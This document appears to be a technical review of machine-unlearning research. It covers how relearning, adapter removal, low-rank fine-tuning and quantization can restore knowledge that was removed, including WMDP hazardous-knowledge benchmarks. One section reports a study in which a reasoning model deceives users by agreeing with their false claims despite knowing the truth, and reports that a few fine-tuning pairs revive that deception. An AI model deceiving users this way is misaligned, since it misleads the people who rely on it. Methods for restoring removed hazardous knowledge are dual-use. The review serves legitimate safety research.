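If changes to the dominant components are the easiest to reverse, an unlearning method should avoid relying on them. Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes those components from the activations before it computes the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, vₖ⟩ vₖ

The K directions in the sum are the average activation and the top K − 1 principal components. RMU's forget term ‖h − c·u‖², for example, becomes ‖P(h) − c·u‖². The loss no longer depends on the dominant part of the activations, but the weight updates can still affect that part because the same weights produce it and the rest of the activations.

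The researchers added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers as unrelated as possible to the original outputs. They also tested it with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant components from the gradients instead of the loss. They had each model unlearn a whole forget set, retrained it on 80% of that set, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The scores below are the highest smoothed accuracy during relearning, in percent, without and with MCU. The "Years" questions cover the dates of twentieth-century events.

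| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biosecurity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 54.6 → 53.9 | 49.8 → 48.7 | 64.3 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 → 52.0 | 58.8 → 57.5 | 51.5 → 49.5 |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5 → 43.3 | 47.6 → 39.5 | 37.4 → 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 → 31.6 | 29.7 → 26.4 | 39.4 → 30.9 |

Without CIR, MCU made little difference except with RMU on Years. With CIR, it lowered accuracy after relearning by about 3 to 9 points. Removing dominant components from the loss alone evidently does not keep most of the forgetting away from them.

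A further comparison does support the choice of components. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when the researchers removed the top 32 directions. When they removed 32 middle-ranked or 32 random directions instead, it was 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, about the same as without MCU. The benefit also persisted when they compared models that had forgotten equally well before relearning, although MCU needed more training steps to reach that level of forgetting.

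Other results fit the theory less well. On the biosecurity questions, leaving the average activation out of the removed directions raised accuracy after relearning to 35.4%, which is worse than not using MCU. On the cybersecurity questions, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, beat MCU. MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM allowed recovery to only 28.5% there, though MCU did better on the other two datasets.

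*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) proposed and tested another method based on the geometry of activations. Relearning started from about 40% accuracy on WMDP for every method, and accuracy generally recovered more slowly with the paper's method than with the others. The method delayed recovery but did not prevent it, since accuracy still rose substantially as relearning continued.

### Recovery from retained data in image classifiers

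*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied recovery in image classifiers, which are small enough that a control model can be retrained for comparison. The main model was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights and was trained on 50,000 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

The forget set was 500 unusual images of aeroplanes. Accuracy on ordinary images could not show whether unlearning had worked, because a model trained without them would still recognise them from the other aeroplanes in its training data. The retrained control classified slightly less than half of the unusual images correctly.

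Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on these images to around 50%, which appeared to match the control. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten images. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% after SCRUB, after training with random labels, and after Circuit Breakers, a method that changes activations much as RMU does. This took only ten passes over the retain set, compared with 300 passes in the original training. The control stayed at about 50% after the same further training, so the retained images could not have taught the models the forgotten labels, and the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

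Siddiqui and colleagues repeated the test with unusual images from all ten classes and again saw accuracy reach nearly 100% for many methods, while the control's accuracy stayed very low. Recovery was somewhat weaker when they replaced the retained images with new ones from the test set. The retained images may work better because the original weights already fit them closely, so training on them again pulls the weights back towards their original values.

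### Distance from the original weights

The researchers looked for properties of the weights that predict which models resist relearning. One was the L2 distance between the original weights w₀ and the unlearned weights w, the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Models whose weights moved farther during unlearning generally resisted relearning better.

The other was linear mode connectivity. The researchers formed mixtures (1 − t)w₀ + t·w, with t from 0 to 1, and measured the accuracy of each. For SCRUB, accuracy stayed high along the whole path. For the retrained control, it fell sharply in the middle, which indicates that the two models are separate solutions with a barrier between them. The more resistant unlearning methods also had such a barrier, but distance was the more reliable predictor.

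Siddiqui and colleagues used these findings to design three methods. The most direct, Weight Dist Reg, adds a regularization term that rewards distance from the original model. In outline, it minimizes

L_retain(w) − λ‖w − w₀‖

where L_retain is the ordinary loss on the retain set and λ sets the strength of the reward. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. A third method tries to create a barrier by raising the loss halfway between the two models. On CIFAR-10 it produced the barrier but left the weights fairly close to the original, and it resisted relearning less well than the other two.

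With Weight Distortion, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from 45.8% after unlearning to 58.6% after further training on the retain set. This is far below the near-complete recovery seen with SCRUB, though still above the control. A single pass of repair training gave almost the same protection. But the model was less accurate on ordinary images, classifying 89.6% of the test images correctly after relearning, compared with about 94% for a model that unlearning had barely changed.

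The regularization was also sensitive to its settings. Weight Dist Reg did well on ResNet-18 but was vulnerable to relearning when the researchers used the same settings on the larger ResNet-34.

### What carries over to language models

Training on retained data can bring back unlearned facts that the data does not contain, which suggests that the model still held them. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) made two small Llama models unlearn some of the invented authors in the TOFU dataset, then trained the models for one pass on the retain set, which leaves those authors out. Because the authors are invented, a control model that never saw them cannot guess most of the facts. The researchers measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word once it has seen the beginning. In the one-billion-weight model, the training raised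 extraction strength from 0.086 to 0.284 when the unlearning method was gradient ascent, and from 0.105 to 0.412 when it was RMU. The retrained control stayed at about 0.06.

The effect was less uniform in the three-billion-weight model. Extraction strength rose from 0.120 to 0.331 after gradient ascent, but only from 0.082 to 0.108 after NPO. The near-complete recovery in image classifiers is therefore a poor guide to how much a language model will recover from retained data.

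Distance is a much weaker predictor in language models. Across 30 unlearned models, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between distance and the rise in extraction strength, where −1 would mean greater distance always went with less recovery. They also added random noise to most of the weights of a 14-billion-weight model. The noise moved the weights nearly as far as the researchers' own unlearning method did, and further training did not raise accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. But the noise had lowered that accuracy only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so there was almost nothing to recover.

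A better predictor was whether unlearning had changed weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. This measure had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery. The reason is the same as in the toy model, where training on (3, 0) could not change the second weight. In a linear layer, each weight's gradient is a multiple of its input's activation, so text that leaves an input at zero cannot change the weights attached to it. This protection weakens when the new training data includes part of the forget set, because that text activates the inputs again.

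Quantization can restore unlearned knowledge in language models, but it did not do so in the image classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that language models are more vulnerable because they have far more weights, so unlearning changes each weight very little.

Damaging the weights and then repairing the model also seems to work for language. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, but it still relearned Korean much faster than the control learned it. A model trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the control, so the difference came from what remained in the bilingual model's weights.

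UNDO shrinks the weights of an unlearned model, adds random noise, and trains the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. More damage gives more protection against relearning but requires more repair. In the small-scale language and arithmetic tests, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a retrained control and used 60–80% as much computation as retraining.

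## Do low-rank adapters make reactivation worse?

Adapters clearly make reactivation worse when a developer keeps the unlearning update in a separate adapter, because anyone who holds the files can delete it and recover the original model. There is much weaker evidence for two stronger claims, that an unlearned model relearns faster through a new adapter than through full fine-tuning, and that the low-rank shape of an unlearning update makes it easier to undo. The experiment behind the first claim used learning rates that differed by a factor of fifty. The main studies of low-rank shape measured the accidental loss of ordinary abilities rather than the return of unlearned knowledge.

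### Removing the adapter

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (*BLADE*, 2026) built an unlearning method that trains only adapters and leaves the original model unchanged. They consider this a benefit because a developer can switch the adapters off to roll back a bad deletion, find a fault or prepare for the next request.

For each token of the forget set, BLADE's loss is

max(0, τ · log V − H(p))

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p is the model's prediction for the next token, and H(p) is the entropy of that prediction, a measure of how uncertain it is. The highest possible entropy is log V, and the researchers set τ to 0.7. Once a prediction is 70% as uncertain as a uniform guess, its loss is zero and training stops pushing on it, whereas gradient ascent never stops. Before each forgetting step, BLADE takes three training steps on the retain set to repair damage. It also penalizes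 any retain-set loss above a budget, and the weight of this penalty rises ten times faster after a breach than it falls afterwards.

The resulting models score very well on quizzes. After unlearning 20 TOFU authors, Llama-3.2-1B gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.009, compared with 0.116 for a retrained control. By this measure, it had forgotten more than a model that never saw the data. BLADE models sometimes answered questions about forgotten material with meaningless strings of tokens. Deleting the adapter would still restore every answer exactly, without data or training.

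Merging closes this route only to people who lack the original weights. If the developer started from a public model that had already learned the unwanted material, an outsider can download that model. Merging therefore matters most for facts that a developer added in private fine-tuning, as TOFU did with its facts about invented authors.

### Merging the adapter

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tested whether unlearning a behaviour, rather than knowledge, lasts longer after a merge. They asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, factual questions it could answer correctly. They then repeated the questions with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that told the model to agree with the user, who suggested a wrong answer. The model often repeated the user's false claim, sometimes after stating the truth in its reasoning.

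Each item in their forget set pairs a question asked under pressure with the same question asked in a neutral setting, and they kept only items where the model's answer changed. Their basic method, counterfactual distillation, trains the model to give under pressure the reasoning and answer that it gave without pressure. They trained a rank-16 adapter this way for 500 steps. On 273 held-out questions, the share of answers that an automatic check flagged as repeating the false claim fell from 71.1% to 1.1%.

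The relearning test consisted of fine-tuning the unlearned model on deceptive answers from the forget set, one question-answer pair per step. The test was run with the adapter still separate, and again after merging the adapter into the model and attaching a new one.

| Relearning pairs | Flagged answers, separate adapter | Flagged answers, merged adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.2% | 2.2% and 3.3% (two runs) |
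| 25 | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 72.5% | 78.4% |

Merging bought the model somewhere between ten and twenty-five steps of resistance and no more. Even that delay may have little to do with merging. In the unmerged runs, the attack evidently continued to train the unlearning adapter itself, while the attack on the merged model had to start a new adapter from zero. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the gradients for the two halves of an adapter are

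for B: (α/r) · G · Aᵀ  for A: (α/r) · Bᵀ · G

A new adapter has B = 0, so A receives no gradient at the first step, and B can act only through the random directions in A. In an existing unlearning adapter, A and B already point in directions that control the behaviour. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni et al., 2026) reports a similar slow start in a mathematical model of a two-layer network, where the adapter's initialization delayed learning of a second task. Attaching a new adapter to the unmerged model, or fully fine-tuning the merged one, would separate the effect of merging from the effect of starting with a new adapter.

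Results from a second model show no consistent protection. Tang and Khanna also trained a hardened version of their method, which simulates relearning during unlearning and trains the model to stay honest afterwards. On a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, an attack using ten pairs raised the flagged share to 10.7% when the hardened adapter was kept separate and to 19.4% when it was merged. But the attack on the merged model used a rank-64 adapter, so this comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

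The flagged shares also overstate how much deception returned. In an audit of relearned answers, a language model classified only 52% of the flags after training on forget-set pairs as real deception; most of the others were presumably honest errors or mentions of the false claim. Some of the deception was also newly learned rather than revived, since the same ten pairs made the original QwQ-32B give in on 44% of the questions where it had previously held firm. Relearning in the unlearned model was still much faster than this new learning. Pairs about ten questions outside the training set worked even better than forget-set pairs, raising the flagged share to 78.8%.

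Ordinary further training had almost no effect. After 100 steps on the model's own honest answers to neutral questions, the share was 2.2% for QwQ-32B and 5.8% for the DeepSeek model. Benign relearning was therefore not a problem for this behaviour, although it often is for facts.

A simple classifier using the unlearned models' activations could still distinguish pressured prompts from neutral ones with 93–99% accuracy. In a late layer, however, unlearning had shifted the activations for pressured prompts to the opposite side of their usual position. The models apparently still detected the pressure and then applied a correction, which a few training steps could cancel.

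Counterfactual distillation also taught the model to ignore its system prompt, a side effect that does not show up in deception scores. After unlearning, the model kept only 2 of the 30 secrets that the prompt told it to keep, compared with 27 before. A modified method, PACT, adds to the training examples a sentence in which the model acknowledges the pressure and decides not to yield, and it also trains on harmless instructions. The PACT model kept 28 secrets, but ten forget-set pairs still raised its flagged share to 59.3%. Every unlearned model in the study used adapters, so these experiments cannot establish whether unlearning with full fine-tuning would have lasted longer.

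### Relearning through a new adapter

An outsider can attach an adapter to any unlearned model whose weights are public, whatever unlearning method the developer used. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* used rank-8 adapters in most of its experiments, both to unlearn the TOFU authors and to relearn them. In a further comparison, it unlearned by updating all the weights of Llama-2-7b-chat, then relearned either through an adapter or by updating all the weights again.

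Questions that shared the form of the forgotten ones restored more names than questions on the same topic in both full and adapter relearning, so the effect of form does not depend on adapters. But relearning through an adapter was faster and recovered more than full relearning, whether the knowledge had been unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. The paper suggests that adapters recover knowledge quickly because they restrict training to a small set of low-rank parameters, and warns that their efficiency may make relearning a greater threat.

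The learning rate was 0.0001 for the adapter and 0.000002 for full fine-tuning, though both kinds of relearning ran for up to 47 steps with 16 examples per step. Adapters normally need a higher rate, so using the same rate for both would have been unfair. But the difference makes it unclear whether the adapter did better because of its low rank or because each step changed the model more.

A rough calculation suggests that step size was at least part of the reason. Suppose that both runs used an Adam-type optimizer, which moves each trained number by about the learning rate at every step. In full fine-tuning, each weight then moves by about 0.000002. The adapter had α = 32 and r = 8, so it multiplies BA by 4. With the usual random starting values for a layer 4,096 numbers wide, the entries of A have a typical size of about 0.009. After the first step, the entries of B have a size of about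 0.0001, and the typical change to a weight is

4 × 0.0001 × 0.009 × √8 ≈ 0.00001

That is about five times the change in full fine-tuning, and the gap can widen once A also starts training. Full relearning might have caught up with a higher learning rate or a few hundred more steps.

Tang and Khanna relearned the same ten pairs in their hardened models through the same adapter, changing only the learning rate, and the results show how much that rate can matter.

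| Learning rate | Flagged answers, QwQ-32B | Flagged answers, DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.0001 | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.0002 | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.0003 | 72.9% | 49.5% |

Tripling the learning rate turned an apparent success into a failure. These models are probably unusually sensitive to the learning rate, because their training simulated an attack at a rate of 0.0001 and did little to prepare them for other rates. But the learning rates in the TOFU comparison differed by a factor of 50, far more than the range in this table.

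A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each kind of training, or compare the two after they had changed the weights by the same amount. Until someone does that, the result is poor evidence that low rank itself speeds up recovery. It is still a good reason to include adapters in relearning tests, because they take few resources to train and recovered names quickly at an ordinary setting.

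### How low rank concentrates an update

Any matrix is a sum of pieces, each of which takes the part of the input along one input direction, scales it, and sends it out along one output direction. The scaling factors are the matrix's singular values, and the directions are its singular vectors. The Frobenius norm, a measure of a matrix's total size, is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values.

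A rank-one update with a Frobenius norm of 1 has a strength of 1 in its single direction. An update with the same norm spread evenly over the 16 directions of a rank-16 adapter has a strength of 1/4 in each. Spread evenly over 4,096 directions, it has a strength of only 1/64 in each, because 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1. A low-rank update can therefore overpower parts of the original matrix that a more diffuse update with the same norm would hardly affect.

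Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found traces of this in real models. They compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the original. If even the closest original vector pointed in a clearly different direction, they called the new one an intruder dimension. More exactly, a singular vector y of the new matrix is an intruder if

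max cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the original singular vectors, cos measures how closely two directions agree, and ε is a chosen threshold.

Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned through adapters on mathematics or code had intruders at ranks as high as 256. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, and neither did an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics. The scaling constant α also mattered in RoBERTa, a smaller model. Adapters with α fixed at 8 had intruders even at very high ranks, while setting α to twice the rank produced fewer.

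To test whether intruders do harm, the researchers also shrank the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their strength reversed a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's general language ability, and lowered accuracy on the mathematics test by only 0.1%. The damage grew when they shrank original directions of similar strength instead, so the intruders had caused some of the loss from fine-tuning.

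Despite this, when the model learned only one task, adapters usually harmed its original abilities less than full fine-tuning did. High learning rates and repeated training both reversed that ranking. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each task added new intruders, and the model lost performance on earlier tasks faster than a fully fine-tuned one did, especially at the lowest ranks. They attribute the loss to the accumulated intruders, but they did not repeat the shrinking test on this sequence.

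### When intruders appear

An adapter has to reach a certain strength before it creates an intruder. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for that strength from the singular values σᵢ of the original matrix. For a square matrix it reduces to

θ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all i

and z is a number slightly above the largest singular value. The theory predicts an intruder when the strongest direction of the scaled update, (α/r)BA, exceeds θ. The threshold is lower if many of the original singular values lie close to the largest, because a new direction can then more easily rise above the rest. The formula assumes that the update points in a random direction relative to the original matrix.

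Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters by scaling each update up and down and recording the strength at which an intruder first appeared in each matrix. The formula predicted this strength to within a factor of two in 82% of cases. That is less impressive given that using each adapter's median measured threshold for all its matrices did as well (83%). But the median requires the measurements that the formula is supposed to predict, and it gives every matrix in an adapter the same threshold. A better test is how well the formula identifies which matrices have intruders at the adapter's normal strength. It scored 0.89 on this test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

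Real adapters typically produced intruders at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the theory predicted. Varying z across the range that the researchers considered reasonable typically changed the threshold by a factor of about 2.3 in the main language models.

With rank-256 adapters trained by the same recipe, 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B had intruders, compared with 8–17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and none in OLMo-2-7B. Halving Mistral's learning rate reduced its share to 27%. Low-rank adapters can therefore produce intruders, but whether they do depends on the model and the learning rate.

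Full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold. In Qwen and Llama, its strongest new direction typically had 0.5% to 0.8% of the strength needed. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to dispersion, since the updates spread over roughly 350 to 390 directions. But dispersion can explain only part of the gap. Spreading a fixed amount of change over 385 directions weakens the strongest one by a factor of about 20 at most, and these updates were 100 to 200 times too weak. They must also have been smaller overall, or have followed directions the model already used.

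In another experiment, the researchers strengthened Mistral's adapter only in the matrices predicted to be above the threshold. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 4.9 to 9,340. The same total change in the other matrices raised it only to 39.

### From lost abilities to reactivation

In these studies, "forgetting" means that a model accidentally loses old abilities while it learns something new. None of the models had undergone unlearning, so the studies did not test whether deleted knowledge came back. Any conclusion about reactivation is an inference, and the results support both the inference that low-rank adapters make it worse and the inference that they do not.

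One argument is that intruders make unlearning easier to undo. An intruder damages the model's predictions on ordinary text, so further training on ordinary text should tend to weaken it. If the same intruder suppresses the forgotten knowledge, weakening it could bring that knowledge back, as training on the harmless question did in the toy model. Palit and colleagues' experiment on accidental forgetting fits this argument, since removing one large component of the training update restored most of the lost facts.

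The shrinking test suggests the opposite. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the intruders, the model recovered general language ability and kept the newly trained skill almost intact. In unlearning, the newly trained skill is the failure to produce the forgotten answers. If unlearning adapters behave in the same way, weakening their intruders would repair the collateral damage and leave most of the forgetting in place. Testing this would require shrinking the intruders in an unlearned model and then questioning it about the forget set.

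There is little direct evidence on rank, and it does not support the idea that low rank makes unlearning shallow. Tang and Khanna repeated their unlearning on QwQ-32B with a rank-64 adapter, and the change lasted no longer than at rank 16. Ten relearning pairs raised the flagged share to 82.4% at rank 64 and 65.2% at rank 16, and after 25 pairs the two were almost equal. In their work on dominant components, Xiao and colleagues also saw the same pattern of reversal with and without adapters.

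### Evidence in favour of adapters

In theory, an adapter can preserve what a network has already learned. Marchetta and colleagues studied a two-layer network that learns one task fully, then learns a second through either full fine-tuning or an adapter. As the number of inputs grows, training becomes less random, and a set of equations can predict the error on both tasks throughout training. Full fine-tuning quickly raised the error on the first task. The adapter preserved much more of the first task and eventually did about as well on the second.

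This advantage holds when the network's hidden units have not yet specialized in separate features of the first task. Raising the rank stopped helping with the second task once the adapter had enough directions to represent it, but damage to the first task kept growing. The theory therefore supports using the lowest sufficient rank. Freezing the units that mattered most to the first task reduced the damage further, and the researchers saw similar behaviour in small image classifiers.

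Unlearning could correspond to either task. If the first task is the model's general knowledge and the second is forgetting, low rank should limit the damage to general knowledge. If the first task is forgetting and the second is a later user's training, low rank in that training should disturb the forgetting less, which is the opposite of what *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found. But the theory does not cover relearning a forgotten fact that survives in the weights, because that is not a new task.

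Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran BLADE on the Harry Potter books from MUSE, once with adapters and once with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning removed more of the target knowledge, with a score of 0.002 on the forgotten text against 0.110 for adapters. It also did more collateral damage, scoring 0.306 on the retained text, less than half the adapters' 0.658. The researchers attribute the difference to the adapter's limited number of directions. However, they used one random seed and changed nothing else in the method, so the full run probably kept learning rates chosen for adapters. Lower rates might have reduced the damage.

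Fine-tuning the BLADE models on the forget set itself lowered a combined score for forgetting and retained ability by 69% on average. The score fell by 61% for PDU, a competing method that does not confine its updates to adapters. Forget-set training therefore largely undid both methods. The small difference between them is weak evidence about adapters, because the averages come from a single seed and the two methods use different losses. BLADE also started from a higher score in four of the six settings, so its score had further to fall.

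### Why adapters can survive quantization

Adapters appear to have an advantage under quantization. Four-bit quantization allows each weight only 16 values. If a group of weights ranges from −0.08 to 0.08, the allowed values are about 0.0107 apart. Suppose unlearning moves a typical weight by 0.00024. Only about one weight in 44 then rounds to a different value, so the quantized model can behave much like a quantized copy of the original, with the forgotten knowledge restored. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* found on the MUSE collections that unlearning through adapters survives this rounding better than unlearning through full fine-tuning.

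Low rank does not by itself make the changes to individual weights larger. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, an update with a Frobenius norm of 1 changes the typical weight by 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, at any rank. An adapter that moves more weights past a rounding boundary must have made a larger update overall, probably because developers train adapters at higher learning rates. A full update of the same size should move roughly as many weights, though it might also damage the model more.

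The concentration that makes intruders possible may also help unlearning survive compression. Rounding adds small errors scattered over all directions. In the example above, these errors form a matrix whose strongest direction has a strength of about 0.4. A rank-one update with a norm of 1 is well above that, but an update with the same norm spread evenly over 4,096 directions has a strength of only 1/64 in each, which makes it hard to distinguish from the errors.

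A developer can also avoid the problem by quantizing only the base weights and keeping the adapter separate at full precision. Rounding then leaves the unlearning update intact, but deleting the adapter file restores the original knowledge.

### Conditions under which adapters make reactivation worse

A separate adapter is a weakness if outsiders can switch it off or obtain the weights. A developer who publishes the weights has to merge the adapter into them first, and keep the adapter file and the original weights private. Further training could still reactivate the unlearned knowledge.

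The danger of relearning through a new adapter is mainly practical. An outsider with little computing power can train one, and a few dozen steps at an ordinary learning rate have been enough to restore unlearned names. A developer who tests only full fine-tuning at a low learning rate could easily miss this risk. But there is no good evidence that an adapter would still restore knowledge more effectively than full fine-tuning if both used their best settings.

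The shape of the unlearning update would make reactivation worse only if the update were strong enough to create intruders, those intruders suppressed the forgotten knowledge as well as harming performance on ordinary text, and later training weakened them. Repeated deletions make intruders more likely if the developer merges a new adapter each time, since intruders accumulated this way over RoBERTa's six tasks.

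## Can orthogonal updates stop a later deletion from undoing an earlier one?

In principle, orthogonal updates can stop a later deletion from undoing an earlier one, because the earlier deletion stays intact if the later update does not change how the model processes the text used for it. Continual Orthogonal Projection, a recent method, has a proof that this protection can be exact, but only under conditions that its experiments did not meet. In those experiments, the method clearly benefited the model's general abilities. It is still unknown whether early deletions also lasted longer, because the researchers averaged the forgetting scores over all the requests.

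### How often earlier deletions come back

The clearest case comes from image classification. In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) worked with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. They made it forget five classes of the ImageNet dataset, one after another. For each class, they fine-tuned the original model on images of that class and reversed the sign of each resulting weight change. In the simplest version, they averaged the reversed changes from all requests so far and added the result to the original weights.

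Accuracy on the first class fell from 64% to 0% and stayed there for two more requests, then rose to 4% after the fourth request and 16% after the fifth. Accuracy on the fourth class fell to 2% after the fourth request and rose to 8% after the fifth. All these accuracies are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 test images per class, so the rise for the fourth class probably amounts to three images.

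Lin and colleagues attribute the undoing of earlier deletions to conflicts between requests. If one deletion needs a weight to rise and another needs it to fall, averaging cancels the changes. But averaging also shrinks each change to a fifth of its original strength after five requests, so the first deletion would weaken even if no later one opposed it. Accuracy on the retained classes rose from 55.8% to 57.8% over the same five steps, which is consistent with the unlearning as a whole fading.

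Their method, CATA, keeps only the largest 30% of the entries in each change. For every weight, it adds up the remaining entries, takes the sign of the sum, and averages only the entries with that sign. This discards opposing entries. It also prevents much of the dilution, because an entry that appears in only one request keeps its full strength. No deleted class regained accuracy with a small version of CLIP, but with a larger one, accuracy on the fourth class still rose from 0% to 8%.

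A rise in accuracy on a deleted class does not always mean that knowledge has returned. Under LIP, another method in the same comparison, accuracy on the first deleted class rose from 0% to 74% by the fifth request, while accuracy on the retained classes had fallen to 0.01%. A model so damaged that it gives the same answer for most images would produce these numbers.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) processed 20 deletion requests of eight examples each on LLaMA-7B. Their method, TFR-Net, leaves the weights unchanged and turns down selected channels, the individual outputs of a layer. At each request, they ranked the channels by their effect on the forget examples. By requests 16 to 20, only a small share of the top-ranked channels had also ranked at the top in the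 first request, and many of the replacements appeared repeatedly.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the remaining pathways take over the computation that earlier requests suppressed. However, the requests presumably contained different examples, which may depend on different channels even if no pathway takes over. A stronger test would re-rank the channels for the first request's examples after the twentieth request.

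Another result is more relevant to reactivation. TFR-Net switches some dormant channels back on to preserve general ability, but only if they were not important for earlier forget sets. Without that check, final accuracy on forgotten questions was 2 to 4 percentage points higher in all three tests. Switching old channels back on may therefore restore some forgotten answers, although each test had only 100 questions.

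Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, found less of a problem in models that answer questions about pictures. They split a forget set into five parts and deleted them in turn. Later deletions only "mildly affected" the forgetting of earlier parts under every method they compared, while damage to retained knowledge kept growing. But their forgetting scores are averages over all the parts deleted so far, so one part could recover noticeably without changing the average much.

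Repeated deletion can also push forgetting too far. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, used NPO and retain training to make a model forget five groups of TOFU authors, one after another. Before each later group was deleted, the probability of its answers had already dropped substantially. Deleting such a group at the usual strength damaged the model more than deleting the same group from the original model, even when both ended with similar levels of forgetting. Wuerkaixi and colleagues call this cascading degradation. A method for repeated deletion therefore has to keep earlier deletions from weakening without letting further forgetting damage the rest of the model.

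### A worked example

Suppose that a linear model like the earlier toy model has already forgotten the answer for the input (1, 0). A later request damages a useful answer, whose input is (0.6, 0.8), and the developer repairs it by adding (0.3, 0.4) to the weights. The useful answer's score rises by

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5

The deleted answer's score also rises, by 0.3, because the two inputs share their first feature.

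Orthogonal projection removes the part of the update that lies along (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.4). The deleted answer's score no longer changes, and the useful answer's score rises by 0.32 instead of 0.5. A larger step of (0, 0.625) would complete the repair. But if the useful answer depended only on the first feature, no permitted step could repair it.

The projected step leaves the score unchanged only for inputs that are multiples of (1, 0). A paraphrase of the deleted question might have the input (0.96, 0.28), and the step would still raise its score by 0.112.

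### Orthogonal adapters

In a large model, a developer must choose which directions to protect. One option is to keep each request's adapter away from the directions that earlier adapters used.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, process every request with a single rank-8 adapter, which they train to give refusals or random answers on the forget set. Their method, O3, adds a penalty to the training loss:

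loss = L_forget + λ · ‖Aₜ₋₁ᵀ Aₜ‖²

Here Aₜ₋₁ is one of the adapter's two thin matrices after the previous request, and Aₜ is the same matrix during the new request. Both are written with one direction per column, and the penalty is zero when every new column is at right angles to every old one. The constant λ is normally 0.1.

In this design, the penalty can work against keeping the previous deletion, because the deletions share one adapter and Aₜ replaces Aₜ₋₁ in the model. If the penalty reached zero, the model would lose the directions that carried out the previous deletion, which would survive only if training had reproduced its effect along new directions.

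The penalty's effects varied between datasets. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it lowered accuracy on the forgotten training questions from 15.3% to 9.3%. On CLINC150, which tests whether a model can tell what a user wants, it barely affected forgetting (33.3% without the penalty and 35.0% with it) but raised accuracy on retained data from 21.8% to 97.0%. Doubling the penalty strength λ to 0.2 made forgetting worse on CLINC150, raising accuracy on the forgotten data to 51.2%.

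The other half of O3 is a detector. It uses a separate language model, RoBERTa-large, to compare each incoming question with stored information about every forget set and produce a weight between 0 and 1. O3 multiplies the adapter's contribution by this weight, so the original model answers questions unlike those in the forget sets almost unchanged. After three TOFU requests, accuracy on the forgotten authors fell from 85.3% to 15.5%, while accuracy on retained authors fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%. However, if the detector misses a question about forgotten data, the original model can still give the deleted answer.

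Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation Control Unlearning*, object that O3 constrains only one of the adapter's two matrices, so the other can still mix the requests, and that the constraint becomes less effective as requests accumulate. They constrain the adapter's whole update instead. If Cₜ is that update after request t, their penalty is

‖(Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁) · Cₜ₋₁‖²

The first penalty compares the change made for the new request with everything the adapter already holds, so the earlier update can stay in place. A second penalty makes Cₜ act approximately as a rotation of the original weights, and Zhang and colleagues use the angle to measure how far unlearning has gone. As in O3, both penalties discourage unwanted updates without ruling them out, so some overlap can remain if it improves forgetting on the current request.

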